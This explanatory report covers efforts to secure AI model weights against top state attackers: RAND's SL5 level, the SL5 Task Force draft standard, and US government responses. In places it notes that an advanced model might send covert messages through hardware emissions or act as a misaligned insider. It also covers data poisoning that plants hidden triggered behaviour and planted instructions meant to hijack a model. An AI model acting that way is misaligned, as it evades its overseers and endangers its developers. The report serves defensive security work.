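# Whether AI model weights can be secured against the most capable states (RAND Security Level 5)

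## 2024: RAND defines SL5 and judges it out of reach

Security Level 5, or SL5, is the highest of five levels of protection for the weights of advanced AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. A system at SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that the American research organisation RAND (2024) published in May. "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," they wrote. A separate body, the SL5 Task Force, has since drafted a standard for the level.

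Such a system raises three separate questions: whether anyone can build it, whether an AI company could still do its ordinary work inside it, and whether anyone could tell that it worked.

### Why weights

Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of nearly everything a developer pays for: computing power, data and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computing power to run the stolen copy, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

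Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are stolen. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and earlier worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, gave a talk in February 2024 titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His group had spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released publicly. Ladish added that an actor under enough pressure to steal a powerful model is unlikely to run it as cautiously as its developer had planned.

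RAND focused on weights rather than a company's other secrets partly because weights are easier to defend. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes a bulk copy easier to notice or block. Hardly anyone needs to read them in full. Most uses only involve sending the model an input and collecting an output, and a company can build an interface that allows little else. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public web pages or commercial sellers, so the company never had exclusive control of it.

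In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studied the secrets that the first team had set aside, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The team noted that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but can then improve every later model. A company could therefore reach SL5 for its weights and still lose the techniques behind its next model.

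### Thirty-two experts and 38 ways in

RAND based its levels mostly on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people. Six were government national-security staff who specialised in information security, six came from the security industry, and fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Four more were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

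The team drew on these interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach data and networks, physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which ranges from bribery to planting a spy among job applicants. The team included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

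The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacking operation, which RAND labelled OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". Scores ran from 1, for a chance of success of up to 20%, to 5, for a chance above 80%. The team circulated tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. OC5 received a 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, OC4 on nine and OC3 on two.

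The scores assume an average technology company with only basic protections, and "success" means a useful step towards the weights, not the theft itself. But where a vector involves beating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. The score for digital access to an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside world, is therefore especially relevant to SL5. It was 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, which means the experts gave the most capable states a 60 to 80% chance of getting across an air gap in a single operation.

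The scores may also be too low. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate based on known cases will be too low. Public price estimates also mislead, because a flaw that costs $500,000 to find costs a state much less to use if it already has the flaw in stock. Ladish pointed to two thefts by China of secrets the US government had every reason to guard: design data for the F-35 fighter, which the attackers reached through less secure contractors, and 22 million records from security-clearance files.

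### Five attackers, five levels

RAND defined each security level by the class of operation it should withstand.

| Class | Scale of the operation | Matching level, in RAND's words |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
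| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" |

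RAND describes an OC5 operation as having 1,000 people whose skills in hacking, running human agents and physical operations are years ahead of the public state of the art. The operation also has legal cover and access to intercepted communications. The top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for the few operations they care about most.

RAND's definition of SL5 requires less certainty than its definitions of the lower levels. A system at those levels "can likely" stop its attackers, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most of the operations against it. The definitions of SL2 and SL4 also say "most". RAND specified no success rate or time period for SL5, although an OC5 operation may go on for years. A defender who stops most such operations can still lose the weights to one of the others, because the attacker needs only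 one copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the plausible-claim wording in July 2026 for the top level of their own scale.

### The SL5 benchmark

RAND paired each definition with a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimated to be the minimum for that level. A company might implement every measure and still lose its weights to an OC5 operation, or might protect them by other means. RAND offered the benchmarks for calibration and said explicitly that they were not a compliance standard.

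The SL5 benchmark includes everything from the four levels below and adds the following.

SL5 requires weights to be isolated in one of two places. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expected companies to use for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month in any form, about a twentieth of a one-terabyte model. The second is a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that banks and certificate authorities use to hold cryptographic keys and perform operations with them without ever releasing them. RAND's version would hold a model's weights, answer queries and allow limited further training, but would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND expected every model in commercial use to run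 on such devices.

Engineers formally prove that the hardware components on which the weights' security depends do what their specifications describe and nothing else. The limits on the device that holds the weights are built into its hardware, so an attacker cannot remove them with a software update.

Computers leak information through side channels such as timing, power use and stray radio signals. TEMPEST is the name for both spying through such signals and shielding against it. SL4 covers only the simplest of these attacks. At SL5, connections to the outside add noise and delays, and the time a model takes to compute an answer must not depend on the values of its weights.

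Under SL5, a company must protect any system with access to the weights to the standard the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, though it does not need formal accreditation. Several armed guards stand watch at all times. Nobody, however senior, works on the system alone. Staff inspect the devices every week or so for drill holes, swapped cables and bugs, and they physically remove cameras, speakers and wireless modules from the machines.

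SL5 requires a company to write all its software itself or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. Similar sources must continuously vet any hardware that comes from outside the company.

Other measures affect how the company operates. Senior staff get bodyguards and counterintelligence support. A dedicated team searches for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor and to defenders. If a production system goes down, staff cannot plug in an outside device to repair it, even if that would be the quickest fix.

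The last item is eight independent security layers, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. RAND counted a layer as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system. So many layers are needed because a state with a stock of zero-days and the ability to produce unexpected tools quickly will get through some of them whatever the defender does.

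A made-up example shows how much depends on the word "independent". RAND gave no failure rates, so suppose that an OC5 operation gets through any given layer half the time. If the layers really fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is

- two layers: 0.5² = 25%
- four layers: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%
- eight layers: 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

If there is also a 10% chance that a single cause defeats all eight layers at once, such as a tampered chip used throughout or a bribed engineer who knows the whole design, the attacker's chance becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.004, or a little over 10%. That is about 26 times the earlier figure, and no number of extra layers will bring it below 10%. Money is then better spent on preventing the shared cause. This is one way to explain why the benchmark is so strict about suppliers and people working alone.

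### What "not possible" meant

In 2024, the security that SL5 requires was not commercially available. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It wrote in the summary that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible".

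A developer could keep a model in the isolated network and never offer it to anyone, but AI companies earn their money from customers who expect to reach a model online at any hour. Serving them at SL5 would require the weight-holding device, and RAND knew of no existing example. Some of the groundwork from SL4 was also missing. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data even from the machine's operator, was not ready for production use on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and existing versions did not withstand physical attack. RAND also found a particularly large gap in hardware auditing for these chips and for network cards.

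The third obstacle RAND saw was that companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve all the SL5 measures. The benchmark itself relies on that community for its lists of trusted suppliers.

SL5 may still be attainable. The team deliberately excluded from the benchmark any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. To meet the benchmark, companies in 2024 therefore mainly needed to design, build and deploy things that engineers broadly knew how to make. RAND suggested that this might take, for example, five years, and was unsure whether anyone would start without prompting.

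The weight-holding device does not fully fit that description. RAND listed several open questions about it, some of which look like research problems: how such devices would synchronize weights across many chips during training, whether one device may copy weights to another, and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers and training signals. The benchmark is also only an estimated minimum, so five years of successful engineering would deliver the listed measures, but they might not stop an OC5 operation.

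### Where the experts split

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over the details of SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to secure weights against every attacker, including states, which would make most of the SL5 benchmark wasted effort. Others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case a company could meet the whole SL5 benchmark and be no safer from such an operation.

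Experts disagreed most about measures that would reduce productivity and change how people work together. For example, some insisted that the number of people with authorised access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. By contrast, experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step.

I would expect more interviews to narrow this split only a little,

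 because the two sides disagree about what the top states can do, and most of the evidence on that is secret. Professional background plays a part as well. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for the 2026 study, some of those from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states.

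### Five years or never

Ladish, who was among the optimists about feasibility, said in a February 2024 talk that securing weights was one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it requires no new fundamental science. Specialists already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware. Modern phones contain security chips that stay secure even when an attacker controls the rest of the device, and data centres could use something similar. But he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage against rivals that did not. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few of them to SL4.

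His talk adds less independent support than it may seem. He took the five-year figure from RAND's interim report and conversations with its authors, and said he could not judge whether it was right. The budget share was his own guess.

A former security professional was much more pessimistic in an online forum exchange about RAND's levels. Another participant had proposed a test for SL5, that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. The critic replied that nobody could protect a file in use against such an attacker for that long, with RAND's measures or any others, and that RAND had left out a range of standard espionage techniques. The critic did not name the techniques, so this part of the objection is hard to check. The proposed test improves on RAND's definition because it sets a probability and a deadline, so a claim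 to meet it could turn out false. The objection about files in use concerns the largest gap RAND found, which is protecting a model while it serves customers.

The critic also objected that companies would never adopt the measures, even if they worked. In the critic's experience, clients who asked for high assurance refused it once they heard what it required, then installed something much weaker and called it equivalent. The critic saw the start of this in RAND's own benchmark, which calls for "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", although a completely isolated network has no external connections. RAND allowed them for uses critical to production, which complete isolation would prevent.

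## 2025 to mid-2026: the SL5 Task Force drafts a standard

RAND described what an SL5 system should withstand and left most of the engineering to others. In March 2025 a group of engineers and security strategists formed the SL5 Task Force to do that engineering. Lisa Thiergart, who had founded a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, led the task force with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosted it. A year later Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft (version 0.1) of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

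The Task Force had around 40 members in May 2025. By March 2026 about 100 people were working on its technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. A separate group of executives advised on direction. The acknowledgements list Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic; Dane Stuckey, the top security officer at OpenAI; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Contributors did not necessarily endorse the contents.

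### An option for 2028

The Task Force wants AI companies to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. (The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months.) The Task Force does not ask them to operate at SL5 today. Security on this scale slows research, so a company has reason to put it off until its models are valuable enough for a state to make stealing them a top priority. But if weights leak before the decision or during the switch, the leak can't be undone, so the company would have to guess correctly when a state will start seriously trying to steal them.

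Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times, such as construction, hardware procurement and a system for vetting staff, because nobody can put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in six months. A company that met every requirement in it would still not be at SL5. Version 0.1 is an overlay, a set of additions to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, recommends the same approach until a standard specific to AI exists. Later versions of the SL5 overlay will build on the controls that the US Department of Defense applies to classified cloud systems.

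Thiergart (2025), in a talk titled *Security*, argued that telling companies to copy the government's methods wholesale would fail. She said that US security clearances take too long and that many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Government programmes also divide information so strictly among their staff that a company in a race would lose too much productivity by doing the same. Finally, the best engineers would not agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

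The draft standard uses RAND's OC5 attacker but extends protection beyond weights to research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, data going into models, and the models' outputs. It addresses sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned AI model as a possible insider threat, but they left measures specific to that threat for later versions.

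### From the outer wall to the weights

The outermost layer is the building. Every device on the protected network must be in a "Red Zone", a space that meets an applicable subset of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed enclosure, without windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and power conditioning stops attackers from using the power line to infer what the machines are doing. People enter through small vestibules with two interlocking doors, which stop anyone from following a colleague in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside.

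The draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decide whether a room meets the rules, whereas the government decides this for an intelligence site. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the company's own approval gives meaningful assurance. The answer matters to anyone outside the company who wants to know whether it has reached SL5. The Task Force has continued to work on the building rules, and NIST (2026) scheduled a talk on "AI705", the Task Force's adaptation of ICD 705, for a July 2026 workshop on AI data-centre security.

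The SL5 network sits inside the Red Zones and has no connection to any outside network. It can span several data centres and offices, including some in cities such as San Francisco, so engineers need not move to a remote site. Encrypted links join the sites. At each connection, traffic passes through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose it. This follows an NSA practice known as the "Rule of Two" and is a small example of the independence between layers that RAND wanted. The air gap is still weaker than that of a single sealed room, because long links cross ground that the company does not control.

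The weights are in weight enclaves, isolated zones within the network. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, answering queries and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Racks that process protected models need their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason is that an advanced model might be able to send covert messages by varying the hardware's emissions.

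Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there, so a researcher cannot open a session and try things out on the weights. AI models write and run their own experiments in confined environments on the wider SL5 network, where code does not need full human review. This keeps automated research fast but slows down people who study a model's internals, since they often need to see one result before deciding what to run next.

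Nobody knows how much all this would slow a company down, and the draft contains no cost estimate to compare with Ladish's guess of a third of the budget. According to a project listing by the research training programme MATS, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the Task Force planned to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies and measure researchers' productivity behind an air gap. The next version of the standard was also under way.

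### How fast weights can leave

The last barrier around an enclave is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it. The limit slows all outgoing data alike, so it still works if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief who had the whole connection would need

- at 1 gigabit per second: 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours
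- at 1 megabit per second: 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

If the thief could hide only 1% of the traffic among legitimate outputs, the theft would take about 50 years instead of 185 days. Compressing the weights first would shorten all these times.

The draft has companies choose their own limit, based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold among their open questions. RAND, by contrast, gave a benchmark of 50 gigabytes a month, an average of roughly 150 kilobits per second. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take 40 months to leave, though an OC5 operation might last even longer.

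Output limits had already caused what RAND called a "heated debate" among the experts it interviewed. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and couldn't be imposed without severely harming it.

The answer depends partly on how much output a company needs. If 10,000 copies of a model inside an enclave each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they produce 16 megabits per second. A limit high enough to allow that output would also let a thief send out 2 terabytes of weights in under 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the company could send less by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model on the wider network carry it out. If such methods cut the output by 95%,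 the limit could fall to 0.8 megabits per second and the theft would take about 230 days.

On these made-up figures, the optimists' case is strongest for a company that uses a very large model internally and needs little output from it, and weakest for a small model with many users. The draft applies the method only where models are much larger than the outputs a company needs, and requires other controls elsewhere.

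A limit on volume also does little to protect a company's research secrets. Thiergart pointed out in her 2025 talk that an important technique may be only a couple of lines of code. A 100-kilobyte file passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in under a second.

### Training in more than one place

The output limit causes the most trouble for companies that train one model across several data centres. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities may not connect directly over a network. Companies must use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the limit.

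Sites that train a model together keep exchanging updates, which can be about as large as the model itself. At 1 megabit per second, a single 2-terabyte update would take half a year. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make this kind of training infeasible. They suggest one workaround, which they call speculative. Several sites would do reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately and synchronise once a day by carrying drives between them. Otherwise a company would need to fit its largest training runs into one place. Carrying drives is also risky because a courier may have a complete copy of the weights, protected only by the encryption and whoever controls the keys.

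Fast network links between enclaves would remove the problem, but the Task Force did not know whether any long-distance link could be secured against a capable state, even with several encryptors in series. It asked for evidence on this and for ideas on how to train over physical media. The question became more urgent later in 2026, after AI models found new weaknesses in cryptography.

### What the chips must do

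Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to compute with them. Under the draft, decryption would happen only inside the accelerator. The accelerator receives encrypted data and blocks the host computer's access to the relevant part of the accelerator's memory. It then decrypts the data, does the computation and encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. An attacker with full control of the host would see only encrypted data.

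For this to work, the chip's hardware must hold a secret key from the factory that it can use to prove its identity and show which firmware it is running. It must also refuse unsigned code and encrypt its traffic with other accelerators. The cores and memory that handle decrypted data must resist physical tampering, and might wipe themselves if someone tries it.

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators fall short of this because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to control them. A flaw in the host processor could therefore expose the weights. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, although an OC5 attacker might well try one.

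On current accelerators, an attacker who controls the host can also combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues name two possible remedies for these "composition attacks". One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator does not have to trust the main processor. The accelerator's firmware checks that operations follow an approved sequence. The other is to run only "fused kernels", programs that each bundle many small operations, after engineers have verified that the programs cannot leak data alone or in combination. A company could do this without the chip maker's help, but its software might become more complicated. As the draft describes them, neither remedy would stop someone with physical access to the chip.

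Chip makers have to add security features before a design goes to manufacture, and these features take years to develop. A company that wants suitable chips in 2028 therefore has to persuade its supplier to include them long before it places an order. Thiergart and colleagues did not know whether accelerators that meet the requirements would be available in time.

### Who may go in

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from jobs with ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custodians of the weights at SenL-5. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources that private firms may lawfully use. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

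Obligations grow with each level. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and custodians must accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, including at least one custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest scheme private companies can feasibly run, but leave open whether any private vetting is enough for SL5.

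The rule on access to Red Zones looks hard to apply. Only people cleared to SenL-5 may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But every terminal on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, including those in city offices. A company with several hundred researchers would have to clear nearly all of them to SenL-5, which would make the top level, meant for custodians, much less selective. Otherwise custodians would have to escort the researchers all day, which would take up the time of the people the company trusts most.

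### Data that comes in

An air-gapped network still needs data from outside, and an attacker can plant something malicious in it. Poisoned training data might give a model a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Code or documents might contain instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. An attacker could also use a compromised model to reach the weights, since the companies the Task Force has in mind would use models to write and review code for their own defences.

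The draft requires all outside data to be held in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it. People review what the screening flags, or a sample if there is too much. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs. In the meantime, they require companies to isolate incoming data and pay for research on detection. Unlike RAND's benchmark, the draft depends on new research for one of its defences, partly because it is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

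### Models that never leave the company

The most important choice in the draft is that nobody outside the company can use the models on the SL5 network. Because the public can't reach anything on the network, its designers avoid the problem of serving customers and don't need RAND's weight-holding device. They expect the standard to be used by a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They justify the restriction by arguing that such a company would get more of a model's value from internal research than from selling access to it.

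This works only while the company keeps the model to itself. Once it sells access, a copy of the weights has to run on machines that customers can reach, and a state can steal that copy instead. RAND had warned that less secure copies could undo otherwise comprehensive security. The draft therefore protects a model only until the company releases it. If a company releases each model a few months after training it, an attacker does not have to wait long. The protection is more useful if the company sells weaker models and keeps its strongest for research.

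In May 2025, Thiergart had asked whether a company could keep serving models at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, partly answers him. It describes SL5 facilities that run trained models, with strict internal partitions, one-way data links, and formally verified protocols between the partitions. RAND concluded that engineers could build them today with proven technology, a marked change from its 2024 verdict. But such a facility would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and RAND recommended it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also called for detailed design and prototyping to begin, so its conclusion still rests on a design. Neither RAND's facility nor the Task Force's network suits a commercial service that answers the public over the internet and frequently changes its software.

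## 2024 to 2026: what governments have been asked for and what they have done

In 2024, RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

### What a company cannot supply itself

An OC5 attacker can spend years preparing a job applicant who has a real degree, a clean criminal record and good references. A company that checks these against the sources it may lawfully use will find nothing wrong. Federal investigators can search more records, which might link the applicant to a foreign intelligence service. US law requires agencies to combine government records and watchlists with commercial and social-media data, according to a summary by the reference site PolicyRisk.

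State law makes private vetting harder still. Most leading US AI companies are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's background must tell the candidate the scope of the inquiry. The candidate can also ask for a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. A federal agency could withhold the details and give the company only a recommendation.

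Clearances also make lying riskier. A false statement on the government's SF-86 form is a federal crime, while a lie on a company's private version usually puts only the job at risk. Some criminal law does protect companies. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with AI models, note that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. They know of no case that settles whether computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company granted. The threat of prison is probably more likely to deter an employee whom a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit than to deter a trained officer with a way out of the country.

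Secret threat intelligence matters because security vendors may never have seen an OC5 attacker's tools. An intelligence agency watching the attacker may notice preparations for an attack or recognise a technique from an earlier operation.

The same gap affects testing. Testers who know only public methods can show that a defence is weak, but their failure to break it is little evidence of how it would fare against OC5. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the US intelligence community to attack AI companies' infrastructure. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences were inadequate even though the team used only publicly available tools.

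Companies may also need government equipment. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether commercially available encryptors are strong enough for SL5 or whether companies need "Type 1" devices, which the NSA certifies for classified information and companies cannot freely buy.

### Three routes to government help

For staff vetting, Thiergart and colleagues name three routes: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new legal authority.

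A company with classified contracts can have some of its staff cleared through the existing system. But the government clears contractors for particular classified work, not to protect a company's own secrets, and foreign citizens generally cannot get a clearance. This route might cover a small group responsible for the weights, but it would not cover a whole research staff, since roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures cited by Just Security.

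Sharing information leaves the company in charge of its own hiring and could also cover researchers without a clearance. But an agency may hold back its best information, because a warning can reveal how the agency obtained it.

New legal authority could remove obstacles that the other two routes don't address. Just Security suggests that Congress override California's disclosure procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave its other protections in place. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether companies could monitor staff closely enough under the privacy laws of California and Illinois. Legislation is probably the slowest route, which is a problem for a standard meant to be usable by 2028 or 2029.

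### From voluntary help to a public duty

Proposals for government involvement differ mainly in how much choice they leave to companies. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues for partnership. It covers models that companies use internally, the kind the SL5 draft is designed for, and warns that Chinese hackers might come to know more about them than American officials do. It therefore recommends that the government find out what the models can do, brief developers on threats through classified and unclassified channels, and publish voluntary guidance. It also recommends declaring AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector and appointing a lead agency to support it, as the Department of Energy does for electricity companies.

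*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 2026) went further, arguing that Washington must treat the companies' security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". A company can turn down a partnership, and Ladish expected the market to take most companies no further than SL3, which suggests that many would turn down the costly parts.

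In a gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation found that widely used security standards were not designed for a data centre that a single company owns and uses for training. For example, long training runs save regular checkpoints so that they can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but existing standards do not adequately cover its protection. Standard monitoring tools may also be unable to keep up with the traffic between accelerators. Companies have to improvise, so outsiders have no consistent basis for assessing them. The foundation recommends adapting NIST's existing controls, which would provide that basis, but companies cannot use any list of controls to identify which job applicants are spies.

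Banerjee and Aarne would extend RAND's levels to cover tampering as well as theft. An attacker who secretly alters a coding model could make it write flawed software for everyone who uses it. They propose that NIST write voluntary standards against tampering for SL3 first, then SL4, and for SL5 only when the technology is ready. They think defence against OC5 involves unsolved research problems, including how to secure training spread over many machines, whereas RAND had thought that meeting its SL5 benchmark was mostly an engineering problem.

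Part of the difference is that tampering is harder to prevent than theft. A company can compare a finished model with a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version, but during training the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. An attacker may not even need to break in. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents, about 290,000 tokens in all, were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of various sizes. Suppose that the same amount would work on a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and that a filter catches 99.9% of malicious text. The attacker then has to plant

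- 290,000 ÷ 0.001 = 290 million tokens
- 290 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.0003% of the training data

Shielded walls and armed guards do nothing about text that the company itself collects from the public web.

Their programme of test attacks would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in the second year. By the third year, the government could require developers with large federal contracts to take part. They also want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI companies and agencies exchange threat information. Companies would need legal protection to join, because existing antitrust exemptions may not cover sharing details of attacks such as data poisoning.

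### What the US government did

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST responded a year later with a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft lists state-sponsored attackers, industrial spies and insiders among the threats, and it counts AI agents as possible insiders. But it does not grade attackers by skill or budget, so a company that followed all its advice could not tell whether it was protected against OC3 or OC5 attackers.

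Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related project. These areas make up much of the Task Force's draft and include the problems where companies most need government help.

Even within the computing environment, Guo and Tomlinson's recommendations are basic. They advise companies to log queries and answers, verify every user and device continuously, and require human approval before a model goes into use. They mention air gaps and limits on the rate of outgoing data as options for some sites, but set no threshold for either. They also recommend confidential computing without repeating the Task Force's warning about physical attacks, although a data centre's operators have physical access to the machines.

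Guo and Tomlinson call their work a foundation for later guidelines, so these gaps do not make it a failed attempt at SL5. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications had become conditions of federal contracts and that this one might too.

The most direct offer of help came in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint test attacks, help with vetting, joint research and better security at data centres. This list closely matches what companies lack, but the memorandum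 does not commit any agency to a particular service or set a target security level. Trump also ordered the development of methods for testing high-security AI systems, which could eventually help outsiders judge whether a company's defences work.

Some cooperation was visible by the autumn. In August, the NSA had a leading part in a new voluntary programme for testing models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation by China (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies abilities without copying weights, so a company that sells access to a model is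 exposed to distillation however well it guards the weights.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a US House bill of June 2025, called for the NSA to write a playbook on protecting advanced AI from theft. According to the careers site ClearanceJobs, a 2025 intelligence authorisation bill required the director of national intelligence to engage with AI developers. Such guidance and contact would help a company that already wants strong security, but would not oblige a reluctant one to pay for it.

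### Help, control and trust

Critics of state involvement worry that a government which protects the weights will also want a say in how companies use them. NSPM-11 partly supports this worry. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that national security staff depend on. It also requires them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. These conditions apply to AI that the government uses, not to the security partnerships, but a company that took the classified-contract route could still become subject to them.

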